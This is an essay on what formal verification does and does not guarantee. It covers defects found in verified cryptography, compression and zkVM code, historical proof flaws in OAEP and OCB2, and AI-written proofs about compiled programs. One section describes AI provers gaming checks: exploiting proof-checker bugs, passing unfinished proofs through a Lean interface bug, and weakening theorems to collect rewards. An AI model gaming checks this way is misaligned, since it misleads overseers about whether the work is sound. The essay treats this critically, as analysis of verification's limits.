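Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist and one of the two researchers behind Sweet32, replied for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, Symbolic Software responded by reporting three more defects (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen).

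The first was in the specification of ML-KEM, which shortens ciphertexts by rounding numbers below 3,329 to d bits. To expand a shortened number x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, adds half of 2ᵈ so that the result rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ᵈ. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, which belongs in the formula for shortening. With d = 4, the two formulas expand the number 1 as follows:

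standard: (3,329 + 8) / 16 = 208, ignoring the fraction  
specification: (3,329 + 1,664) / 16 = 312, ignoring the fraction

At d = 11, the specification gives the right answer for 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, so Symbolic Software overstates the error when it says the specification is wrong for every input at the values of d that ML-KEM uses.

The second defect was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma, apparently copied from a similar one, which stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only 0 or 1. *Verification Theatre* adds a fourth, a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which undermines the proofs about a version of the code for Intel processors.

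In the first two cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. A proof that the code matches the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake, but nobody had run that proof. Cryspen's build settings made F*, the proof tool, accept the relevant parts and the false lemma without checking them.

Whether Bhargavan was right depends on what "verified" means. No checker had accepted a proof of the false statements about ML-KEM, so these cases don't show a failure of verification in the strict sense. But Cryspen's documentation listed the affected parts as verified, which would have misled a user who trusted it, and that seems more important. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the library must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled the checks for the slowest proofs, including the one with the false lemma. flyingpenguin's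 *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentator's blog post, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cryspen sells verification, and Symbolic Software sells audits and maintains a competing implementation of ML-KEM's predecessor. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. But the defects in hpke-rs aren't in doubt, since Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them. Symbolic Software later wrote 78 tests for ML-KEM. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that a newer version of libcrux passed 54 of them and that the other 24 didn't run.

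### HACL*, Amazon and the translation tool

Bhargavan's reply also describes the mistakes found in HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified code that connects it to particular platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, although it makes up little more than 1% of the total. Bhargavan doesn't say how many bugs they found.

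The two specification mistakes in HACL* were worse than those in ML-KEM because the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs. The HACL* proofs had correctly shown that the code matched its specification, but the code and the specification were both wrong.

Kobeissi's paper sorts the failures in libcrux and hpke-rs into five types, all of which concern the boundary between code with checked proofs and code that people trust without them. It then applies the same classification to Amazon's verified cryptographic code. Kostic, Becker and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* that Amazon's library performs billions of operations a day. Kobeissi found all five types in both projects, but the projects differ greatly in how well the developers document what they have proved and whether they recheck the proofs automatically.

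Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate its Rust code into F*, and the proofs are about the translation. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five programs that compile, pass their tests and translate without a warning, yet contain security flaws that the proofs wouldn't reveal. Kobeissi designed these programs to deceive the tool, so they don't count as defects in libcrux, but a dishonest contributor could attempt the same thing.

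### A compression program written by AI agents

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved it correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know that the code had proofs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105,823,818 runs in all, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

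It did find two other bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs and used the size listed in a zip file for its contents without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It calculates this with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If the size given in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then writes past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

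The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it reveals little about the main theorem, which covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker would send other files. The lack of memory errors probably owes more to Lean than to the theorem, because Lean prevents most such errors in any program. Claude also credited Lean's type system in its assessment. Most of the tools in the test looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could easily have missed a file that lean-zip unpacked incorrectly.

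### SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly. It uses RISC-V instructions and has a set of equations for each one. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes what the Ethereum Foundation's team found when they examined this claim.

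The bug was in how SP1 handled JALR, an instruction that jumps to another part of the program. A RISC-V processor adds two numbers to get the address and then sets the last bit to 0. SP1 didn't clear that bit, and it required the sum to be divisible by 4. If the sum was 1001, a real processor would jump to address 1000, but SP1 couldn't produce a proof and crashed.

The theorem about JALR was still true, because one of its premises was that the sum is divisible by 4. This excluded exactly the cases that SP1 got wrong. According to a comment in the file, somebody could prove the premise later. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it. An attacker might have been able to use the bug to stop a service, but not to prove a false result.

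Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list the premises and conclusion of every theorem and judge whether they made sense. A copying mistake had left one theorem with the premises that a certain value is 0 and that it is 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it established nothing about the instruction. Four theorems about reading two or four bytes from memory used the specification for reading one byte, and their proofs were also unfinished.

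By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. Of the other 11, only JALR had a known bug in the virtual machine itself. The announcement listed several of the proofs' assumptions but gave no indication that three instructions had no theorem.

### Where the defects lay

The table below combines these results. It lists the stack overflow in Verdi under "runtime", although Fonseca and colleagues include it in the shim layer.

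| System | What the proofs covered | Defects found | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves like the source code | 8, plus a handful of crashes | Unverified code 6, specification 2 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | Servers follow their protocols | 16 | Unverified code 10, specification 2, tools 3, runtime 1 |
| HACMS helicopter | seL4 keeps programs apart | No escape from the partition | None |
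| HACL* | Code matches its specification and has no memory errors | 2, plus an unstated number | Specification 2, the rest mostly unverified code |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | Parts of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | 13 | Unverified code 9, specification 3, proof 1 |
| lean-zip | Decompression reverses compression | 2 | Unverified code 1, runtime 1 |
| SP1 Hypercube | 51 of the 62 instructions announced | 11 instructions without a complete, correct proof | Premise that excluded a real bug 1, contradictory premises 1, wrong specification 4, unfinished proof 2, no theorem 3 |

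The comparable counts for CompCert, the distributed systems, libcrux with hpke-rs, and lean-zip total 39 defects. Of these, 26 were in unverified code, seven in specifications, three in tools, two in runtimes and one in a proof. None of the 39 involved a working proof checker examining an invalid step and accepting it. The one false proof was in a file that F* was set not to check, and IronFleet's build program reported success after its prover had crashed.

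This supports the claim that when proofs fail, the fault lies in their premises, but two kinds of defect complicate it. A wrong specification is formally a premise, but users have little reason to suspect it because it belongs to the part of a system that its makers call verified. Seven is probably an undercount, because the program is often correct even when the specification is wrong, as in ML-KEM, and the error can then be found only by reading the specification.

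Some "verified" code, including parts of libcrux and several SP1 instructions, had no checked proof. This problem is separate from false premises and faulty logic. It is also the easiest to detect, because anyone with the files can search them for placeholders such as "sorry" and "admit" and run the remaining checks.

The defects also differ in how much they help an attacker. Repeated nonces let her read messages, but SP1's contradictory premises didn't help her because the instruction worked correctly. Fonseca and colleagues explain that proved code rarely contains an exploitable bug because the programmer has to make a mistake and the specification or the tool must have a matching flaw that hides it, while in unverified code the programmer's mistake is enough.

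These findings don't give a failure rate for verified software. Nobody has counted the verified systems that no one has attacked. Researchers also choose which systems to examine, and they are more likely to publish if they find something. Kobeissi was looking for gaps between claims and proofs, while DARPA had reason to publicise a success.

The totals also aren't comparable, because the effort varied too much. Testers spent six years of processor time on CompCert, more than eight months searching the distributed systems, six weeks on the helicopter and 19 hours on lean-zip. Yang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison because they used the same generator on all 11 compilers, but they stopped testing the commercial compilers after finding a few bugs in each and kept testing CompCert.

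## How proofs are checked, and proofs about machine code

When only people check a security proof, they sometimes miss invalid steps. The published proofs for two well-known schemes, OAEP and OCB2, each had a mistake in the argument itself. Readers took seven years to find the mistake in the OAEP proof and fourteen to find the one in the OCB2 proof.

### OAEP

RSA is unsafe if the sender applies it directly to a message, because an eavesdropper can encrypt a guess with the public key and compare. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway proposed OAEP, which first mixes the message m with a random number r, using two hash functions G and H:

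s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)  
t = r ⊕ H(s)  
ciphertext = f(s, t)

Here f is RSA or any other function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the secret key. The receiver reverses f, computes t ⊕ H(s) to get r, and XORs G(r) with s. If the zeros don't appear, she rejects the ciphertext.

People took the proof to cover attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. The cryptanalyst in the reduction has no secret key, so he needs another way to answer those requests. He treats the hash functions as random oracles and looks through the inputs that the attacker's program has sent to one of them, G. The proof assumed that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without first asking for G(r).

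In 2001 Shoup noticed that an attacker can reuse the victim's r without ever learning it. He imagined a function f that leaves s readable and hides only t, but lets anyone XOR a chosen value into the hidden t. Such a function is still hard to reverse. To read m, the attacker picks any nonzero d and changes the ciphertext so that it contains

s′ = s ⊕ (d followed by zeros)  
t′ = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′)

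The receiver computes t′ ⊕ H(s′), which equals t ⊕ H(s), so she gets r again. The zeros are intact, so she accepts the ciphertext and returns m ⊕ d. The attacker then XORs this with d to recover m.

Nobody knows how to alter an RSA ciphertext this way. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues soon used special properties of RSA to prove that OAEP with RSA is secure after all, though with a loose reduction. Users were therefore safe, but Shoup attributed this to accident. In 2011 Barthe and colleagues checked a proof of OAEP in the proof assistant now called Rocq and corrected small mistakes remaining in the published proofs.

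### OCB2

The mistake in OCB2 led to a real attack. OCB2 encrypts a message and computes its authentication tag in one pass. Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and it became an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can always forge another.

OCB2 combines the cipher E with masks, which are secret values that change with each nonce. The attack involves three of them, 2L, 4L and 6L, and 2L ⊕ 4L = 6L. Let ℓ be a block containing the number 128, the length of a full block in bits. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt ℓ followed by any block M, which gives

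C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 2L)  
C₂ = M ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 4L)

She then sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the same nonce and with M ⊕ C₂ as the tag. The receiver decrypts the block to

C₁ ⊕ ℓ ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) = ℓ ⊕ 2L

and computes the tag that this message should have:

E(ℓ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L) = E(ℓ ⊕ 4L) = M ⊕ C₂

The tags match, so the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent. The attacker needed no computing power beyond a few XORs.

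OCB2 applies a mask both before and after the cipher for most blocks, but only before it for the last block. Rogaway's proof used a lemma that holds only if no mask is used in both of these ways. In the attack, 2L masks the first of two blocks in one message and the last block in the other, a possibility Rogaway had overlooked. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading messages, and ISO dropped OCB2 from the next edition of the standard.

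### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant makes this sort of mistake much harder. In Lean or Rocq, an author who uses a lemma must prove each of its conditions. For OCB2, she would have had to prove that no mask is used in two ways, which she could not have done.

A small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel) checks each proof. It accepts a theorem only if a few rules of inference justify every step. Search tools, editors and AI models can propose steps, but their mistakes don't matter as long as the kernel works. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof, and he describes getting one past it as virtually impossible.

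In 2015 Kunčar and Popescu showed that Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, had accepted a pair of circular definitions that led to a contradiction, from which anyone could prove any statement. Suppose a type T contains only the values "true" and c, and c is defined to be true exactly when T has two different members. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two, so c is true. Isabelle now rejects such circular definitions.

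In 2020 Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. Sozeau's team wrote a new checker for most of Rocq's logic and proved it correct in Rocq. They had to assume part of the theory behind that logic, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

Independent checkers reduce the risk further. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, notes that it has several independent kernels and that users can export a proof and check it elsewhere. An invalid proof then passes every check only if each kernel has a bug that lets it through. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, points out that disagreements between kernels expose bugs.

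Checking a proof with a second kernel doesn't help if the author has added an axiom, which the Ethereum Foundation describes as a statement the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but some shortcuts add others, such as one stating that Lean's compiler calculated a result correctly.

Proof checking does not catch a misstated theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe researchers who asked an AI system to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true, and every kernel would accept a proof of it.

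A careful check therefore has several parts. In 2026, after Claude models wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic rechecked all 29,511 theorems that the result uses. It also ran the proof through a second kernel, confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms, and compared the final statement with the one already in Lean's mathematical library.

### Provers that search for any accepted proof

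Bugs in a proof checker matter more when an AI searches for proofs than when a person does. A mathematician who sees the checker accept a false lemma usually gets suspicious. But developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to an accepted proof. If one attempt in a billion triggers a bug, a human author will probably never encounter it. A training run with billions of attempts will trigger it several times, and the model will then learn to exploit it. For this reason, De Moura warns in his slides that proof assistants must have "no backdoors or exploits."

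DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had a similar problem in 2025. Some of its solutions to competition problems relied on a bug that kept Lean's user interface from reporting an error even though the proof was unfinished. The kernel hadn't accepted these proofs, so a stricter check exposed them.

According to Tolmach and Klaus, an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug in the program. Developers can prevent this by settling the theorem before the agent starts and checking afterwards that it hasn't changed. But a prover that can't change the theorem can still exploit a mistake in it. If a human author accidentally writes contradictory premises, as in one of the SP1 theorems, an efficient prover will probably find the contradiction first, because it gives the shortest proof.

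### Proving compiled code

AI provers have also made it practical to prove theorems about compiled programs. Most software proofs are about source code, so users have to trust the compiler unless someone has proved it correct, as with CompCert, or checked its output, as the seL4 team did on some processors. A proof about the machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor and, as with seL4, invariants that every step preserves. Suppose a loop copies bytes into a 64-byte buffer and register i counts them. If "i is at most 63" holds whenever the processor reaches the store instruction, no input can make the loop write outside the buffer. If the compiler removed the check on i, no one can prove that condition, and the proof fails.

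Leip argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) that this also makes the model smaller, because machine code has simpler rules than a language like C. A single model covers programs in any language, including handwritten assembly. The proofs are much longer, however, which used to rule out the approach for most software.

### 123 open-source libraries

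In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs, all written by Claude, about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned existing tests into theorems. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to a library. Claude proved that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million.

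EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The fuzz tests already existed, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parsing library libexpat, and prepared fixes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, a much stronger property than not crashing.

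Few users run the programs that these theorems cover. Claude proved the theorems for RISC-V processors and a small C library called musl, but Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with a different C library, glibc. A mistake in the source code usually affects every processor, so the bug fixes help those users too. But the theorems don't cover the x86 version, which consists of different instructions. They also cover only the functions that a fuzz test calls, and they don't rule out wrong answers from a library that never crashes.

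### Signal

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more ambitious theorem, about security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for 64-bit Arm. Jonathan Katz, who wrote the textbook with Lindell, is a co-author. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and define "secure".

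The theorems combine the two main kinds of security proof. One part, like the seL4 proofs, relates the machine code to a description of the protocol. The other shows that an attacker can't break the protocol as described. Together they close the kind of gap that allowed the Bluetooth attack. Chaudhuri and colleagues call their proofs the first to link protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

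Signal's guarantees include forward secrecy, which prevents an attacker who steals a phone's current keys from decrypting earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which makes a conversation private again some time after the theft. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs of these properties cover attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the underlying ciphers and other primitives are secure. The proofs therefore depend on hardness assumptions, as the proof for counter mode does.

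A separate proof shows, in a symbolic model, that the initial handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker. The attacker in such a model can intercept and recombine messages but can do only what a list of rules allows, such as decrypting a message when she has the key. This excludes by definition any attack that exploits the mathematics inside a primitive, such as Claude's attack on HAWK. Such a proof covers mistakes in how a protocol uses its primitives, so it applies to a much narrower class of attackers than the phrase "quantum attacker" suggests.

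The verified program is a small command-line tool, linked to libsignal, that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The theorems don't cover group chats, side channels or the rest of the Signal app. They also exclude key generation, so they would all still hold on a phone that picked predictable keys and thereby exposed its owner's messages.

The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases the agents proved that the altered program violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specification constrains the program, because a theorem with contradictory premises would have held for the faulty versions too.

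### An x86 program from start to finish

Zellic, a security company, works with V12 on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. They published a theorem that covers a complete Linux program from loading to exit. Leip believes it is the first such proof for an x86 program that uses glibc.

x86 is harder than RISC-V partly because glibc contains several versions of common functions, tuned for particular processors. The function strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, takes 14 instructions with 4 branches in musl on RISC-V. The glibc version that Leip's team had to analyse has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A simple C program also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins.

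The theorem covers every run but comes with narrow conditions. Leip lists these among others:

- The processor matches the one in the team's test machine.
- A small piece of code that Linux adds to every program is the version on the test system, or is absent.
- Linux never refuses a request for memory.
- The user hasn't changed glibc's settings.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.

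The program must also use a single thread. The theorem still holds if the program crashes while glibc is starting up, though it limits what the program may do before the crash. Leip calls the release a research preview, and at this stage it is more useful as evidence that the method works on x86 than as protection.

The three projects differ more in what they prove than in what they trust:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
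|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit Arm | 64-bit x86 |
| Theorem | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | A Signal test program keeps messages secret and authentic | A program that reaches its main function ends as specified |
| Main premises | Models of RISC-V and Linux | Processor model, security definitions, secure primitives | Models of x86 and Linux, one particular processor, memory always available |

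All three rely on a kernel and on hardware that matches its model. None of the theorems would rule out Spectre or Rowhammer.

### Reading the specifications

AI has reduced the work of proving much more than the work of deciding what to prove. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) is about the part of the Rust compiler that rejects programs likely to misuse memory. People wrote every definition and theorem statement, along with a proof on paper of roughly 100 pages, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then turned into Rocq in about two weeks. Lean FRO says a similar project for Move, a language for blockchain programs, took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months.

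In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work the same way for part of a compression library. Agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions on one function, but people approved every change to the models and specifications.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collect evidence that AI still writes unreliable specifications, which is a good reason to keep people in charge of them. One agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another test, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its servers in agreement. It returned essentially a textbook description of the general protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In one study, AI reviewers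 missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

According to the announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), people reviewed every specification in the Signal project, and the agents picked out about 1% of the code for closer inspection. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. A commenter on Schneier's blog had asked who would read six million lines, given that a paperback has about 10,000. By that measure, the proofs would fill about 650 paperbacks and the trusted part fewer than three. But the trusted part is dense, and few people understand both Arm instructions and cryptographic definitions well enough to notice a mistake in it.

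Some checks don't depend on careful reading. An author can prove that at least one case satisfies a theorem's premises, which would have exposed both the claim about 3ˣ = 5 and the contradictory SP1 theorem. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This can catch a mistake in a processor model, for example, before anyone relies on the model.

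On balance, making proofs easier to produce reduces what has to be assumed. Most of the defects that testers found in verified systems were in the unverified code around the proven parts, and a theorem about a complete program covers all of that program's code. Later proofs can also reuse the same processor model, which gives people more chances to find mistakes in it. For simple properties such as never crashing, one short definition serves thousands of programs, so people have little left to read.

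Security goals differ for every protocol, so the proof depends on the specification stating the right ones. Restoring old bugs tests whether the specification excludes known attacks. This test wouldn't have revealed the gap in the 1984 definition of signatures, because nobody had thought of that attack yet.

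## What a more capable attacker gains against a proved system

If AI can write proofs this quickly, designers could demand them for much more than compression libraries. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would demand proofs for every powerful machine. They argue that proofs are the only reliable defence against an AI attacker far more intelligent than any person.

### The superintelligence argument

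Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible, such as finding two even numbers whose sum is odd. It also can't get a correct proof checker to accept a false theorem, and a checker can be very simple. The one for Metamath, which can express most of mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both programs and proofs, as long as they control the specification and the checker.

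Their plan extends to hardware. Processors would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines would fill only orders that came with one. Terrorists who wanted an AI to design and spread a virus would face a check at every stage, from the data centre to the drones.

They also argue that nothing short of a proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could list every state it can reach. If none is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety, and if one is unsafe, the path to it is an attack. So if no proof of safety exists, the system must have a flaw, and they expect a sufficiently powerful AI to find it.

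An attack can exist that even a very capable attacker has almost no chance of carrying out. Anyone could guess a 128-bit key on the first try, so an attack exists on every system that relies on one. But an AI that made a billion billion guesses a second for ten billion years would try only about one key in a thousand. The lack of a known safety proof doesn't show that an attack exists either, because a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to find. The argument that a more capable attacker will find a way in is much stronger for ordinary software, where finding a buffer overflow takes far less work than guessing a key.

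In 2024 a larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro published a more general plan, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues). The plan has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty. For a delivery drone, it might show that the chance of hitting somebody is below one in a million per flight, given the winds in the world model. The proof wouldn't cover an attacker who jams the drone's navigation unless the world model included that attacker.

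### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has a complete set of formal rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with those rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, such as the air around a drone. He points out that drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash. The helicopter in DARPA's tests had no such proof either, since the seL4 theorems covered only the separation between its programs.

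Omohundro replied that physicists do know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, structures and circuits. This reply is weaker than it seems, because nobody can calculate from the fundamental laws how a whole memory chip behaves. Engineers therefore use approximations and check them by measurement. Rowhammer violated the approximation that a memory cell keeps its charge whatever happens in the next row, without breaking any law of physics.

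His better reply is that designers can build new machines with proof in mind, leaving out features that are hard to model, instead of having to verify existing ones.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a more radical worry. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". That could happen, but none of the hardware attacks described earlier needed new physics.

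To counter physical attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro want devices with sensors for temperature, radiation, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, which would erase their keys if somebody tampered with them. They concede that an attacker could disable such a device by triggering the sensors on purpose. Ideally, they write, designers would prove that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. A proof could cover every attack in a physical model, but the attacker can use effects that the model leaves out.

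### Specifying harm

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a computer that lets in a thief with a stolen password still meets that specification, because the stolen password is a valid credential.

Harm to the outside world is harder to specify. A programmer can prove that her program never overflows its own buffers, but to prove that it never damages anybody else's system, she would need a description of every system it might contact, including flaws nobody has found yet.

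Proofs about biology are even harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Anthropic researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares one proposal for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that time considerably, but proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would still require a model of everything it could do in a human body.

Omohundro has since clarified that he believes a proof exists for any property a system guarantees, and that writing the proof down has many benefits where practical. He doesn't think people can prove whatever safety property they like. He is mainly interested in infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys, and in proofs against a specified class of adversaries. This position is far more modest than the 2023 paper's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", and much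 easier to defend.

Some recent projects have similarly modest aims. ARIA, a British research agency, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the work between long-term theory and applying current tools to real systems. In 2026 ARIA asked for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, written largely by AI, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project that is building verified software for running language models. Many customers' queries can share one graphics processor, so failing to keep them apart could be very serious.

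Opinions differ on how much such work matters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It argues that securing even just the parts people can formally define would leave AI agents far fewer ways to exploit a system. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

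### Impossibility theorems

Other critics argue that verified AI is mathematically impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it behaves in a given way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this to guardrails, which are programs that decide what an AI agent may run on a computer. No guardrail can be both sound, meaning it blocks every dangerous program, and complete, meaning it blocks only dangerous ones. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because anyone can turn a listed program into an unlisted one by adding an instruction that does nothing.

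A proof checker avoids the theorem's limit by giving up completeness. It blocks every program that lacks a valid proof, including many harmless ones. A guardrail that blocked everything would also be sound, so a checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs can come with proofs. Anthropic's work on 123 libraries suggests that number is growing quickly, at least for simple properties.

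*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers an AI that modifies itself. A verifier can check one fixed version, but no algorithm can extend the result to whatever the system becomes. A designer could require a proof for each new version before running it. That preserves the guarantee but may block improvements that nobody can prove safe.

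*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails. NIST, where Vassilev works, says the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt, and recommends continuous monitoring and updates. This is a serious problem for chatbots, whose acceptable behaviour nobody has specified formally. The result doesn't affect theorems about a particular kernel or a particular Signal program.

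Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing neural networks with ordinary programs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted the network's method as Python code, and the team proved the method correct for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and a language model is far more complicated.

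Tegmark also suggests banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban the sale of drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from trials on patients, so the comparison supports careful measurement at least as much as proof.

### From a theorem to a claim about the world

The earlier sections describe attacks on the premises of proofs. Each is a counterexample to the claim in a Defense One opinion article (2025) that a proved system will behave as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined".

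Herley and van Oorschot explain what is wrong with such claims in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). A deductive statement follows with certainty from its axioms and no observation can contradict it, so it can't by itself guarantee anything about the world. Statements about the world rest on observation, and a later observation can always overturn them.

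One of their examples is Newton's formula for a falling object in a vacuum. It predicts that a brick and a feather dropped from 20 metres will both land after about two seconds. The mathematics is equally valid for both, but the prediction is good for the brick and far off for the feather. The formula doesn't show which objects air resistance will slow down, so somebody has to drop them to find out.

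The seL4 theorem that a spy program can't learn a key is likewise certain only as a statement about the model. Applying it to a circuit board in a car makes it a prediction, and any reason to doubt that the model fits the board is a reason to doubt the prediction.

Proofs are still useful. Herley and van Oorschot accept that deductions from well-tested premises can give accurate predictions, as deductions from Newton's laws do. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats a proof's stated limits as a strength, because other people can inspect them. The remaining doubt is about the premises, and a simple calculation shows how that doubt limits what an attacker can gain.

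### A simple model of the risk

The model below is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose a system has a valid proof, and its premises cover everything the system's security depends on. An attacker can then succeed only if a premise is false and she manages to exploit it:

P(breach) = P(some premise is false) × P(attacker finds and uses the gap)

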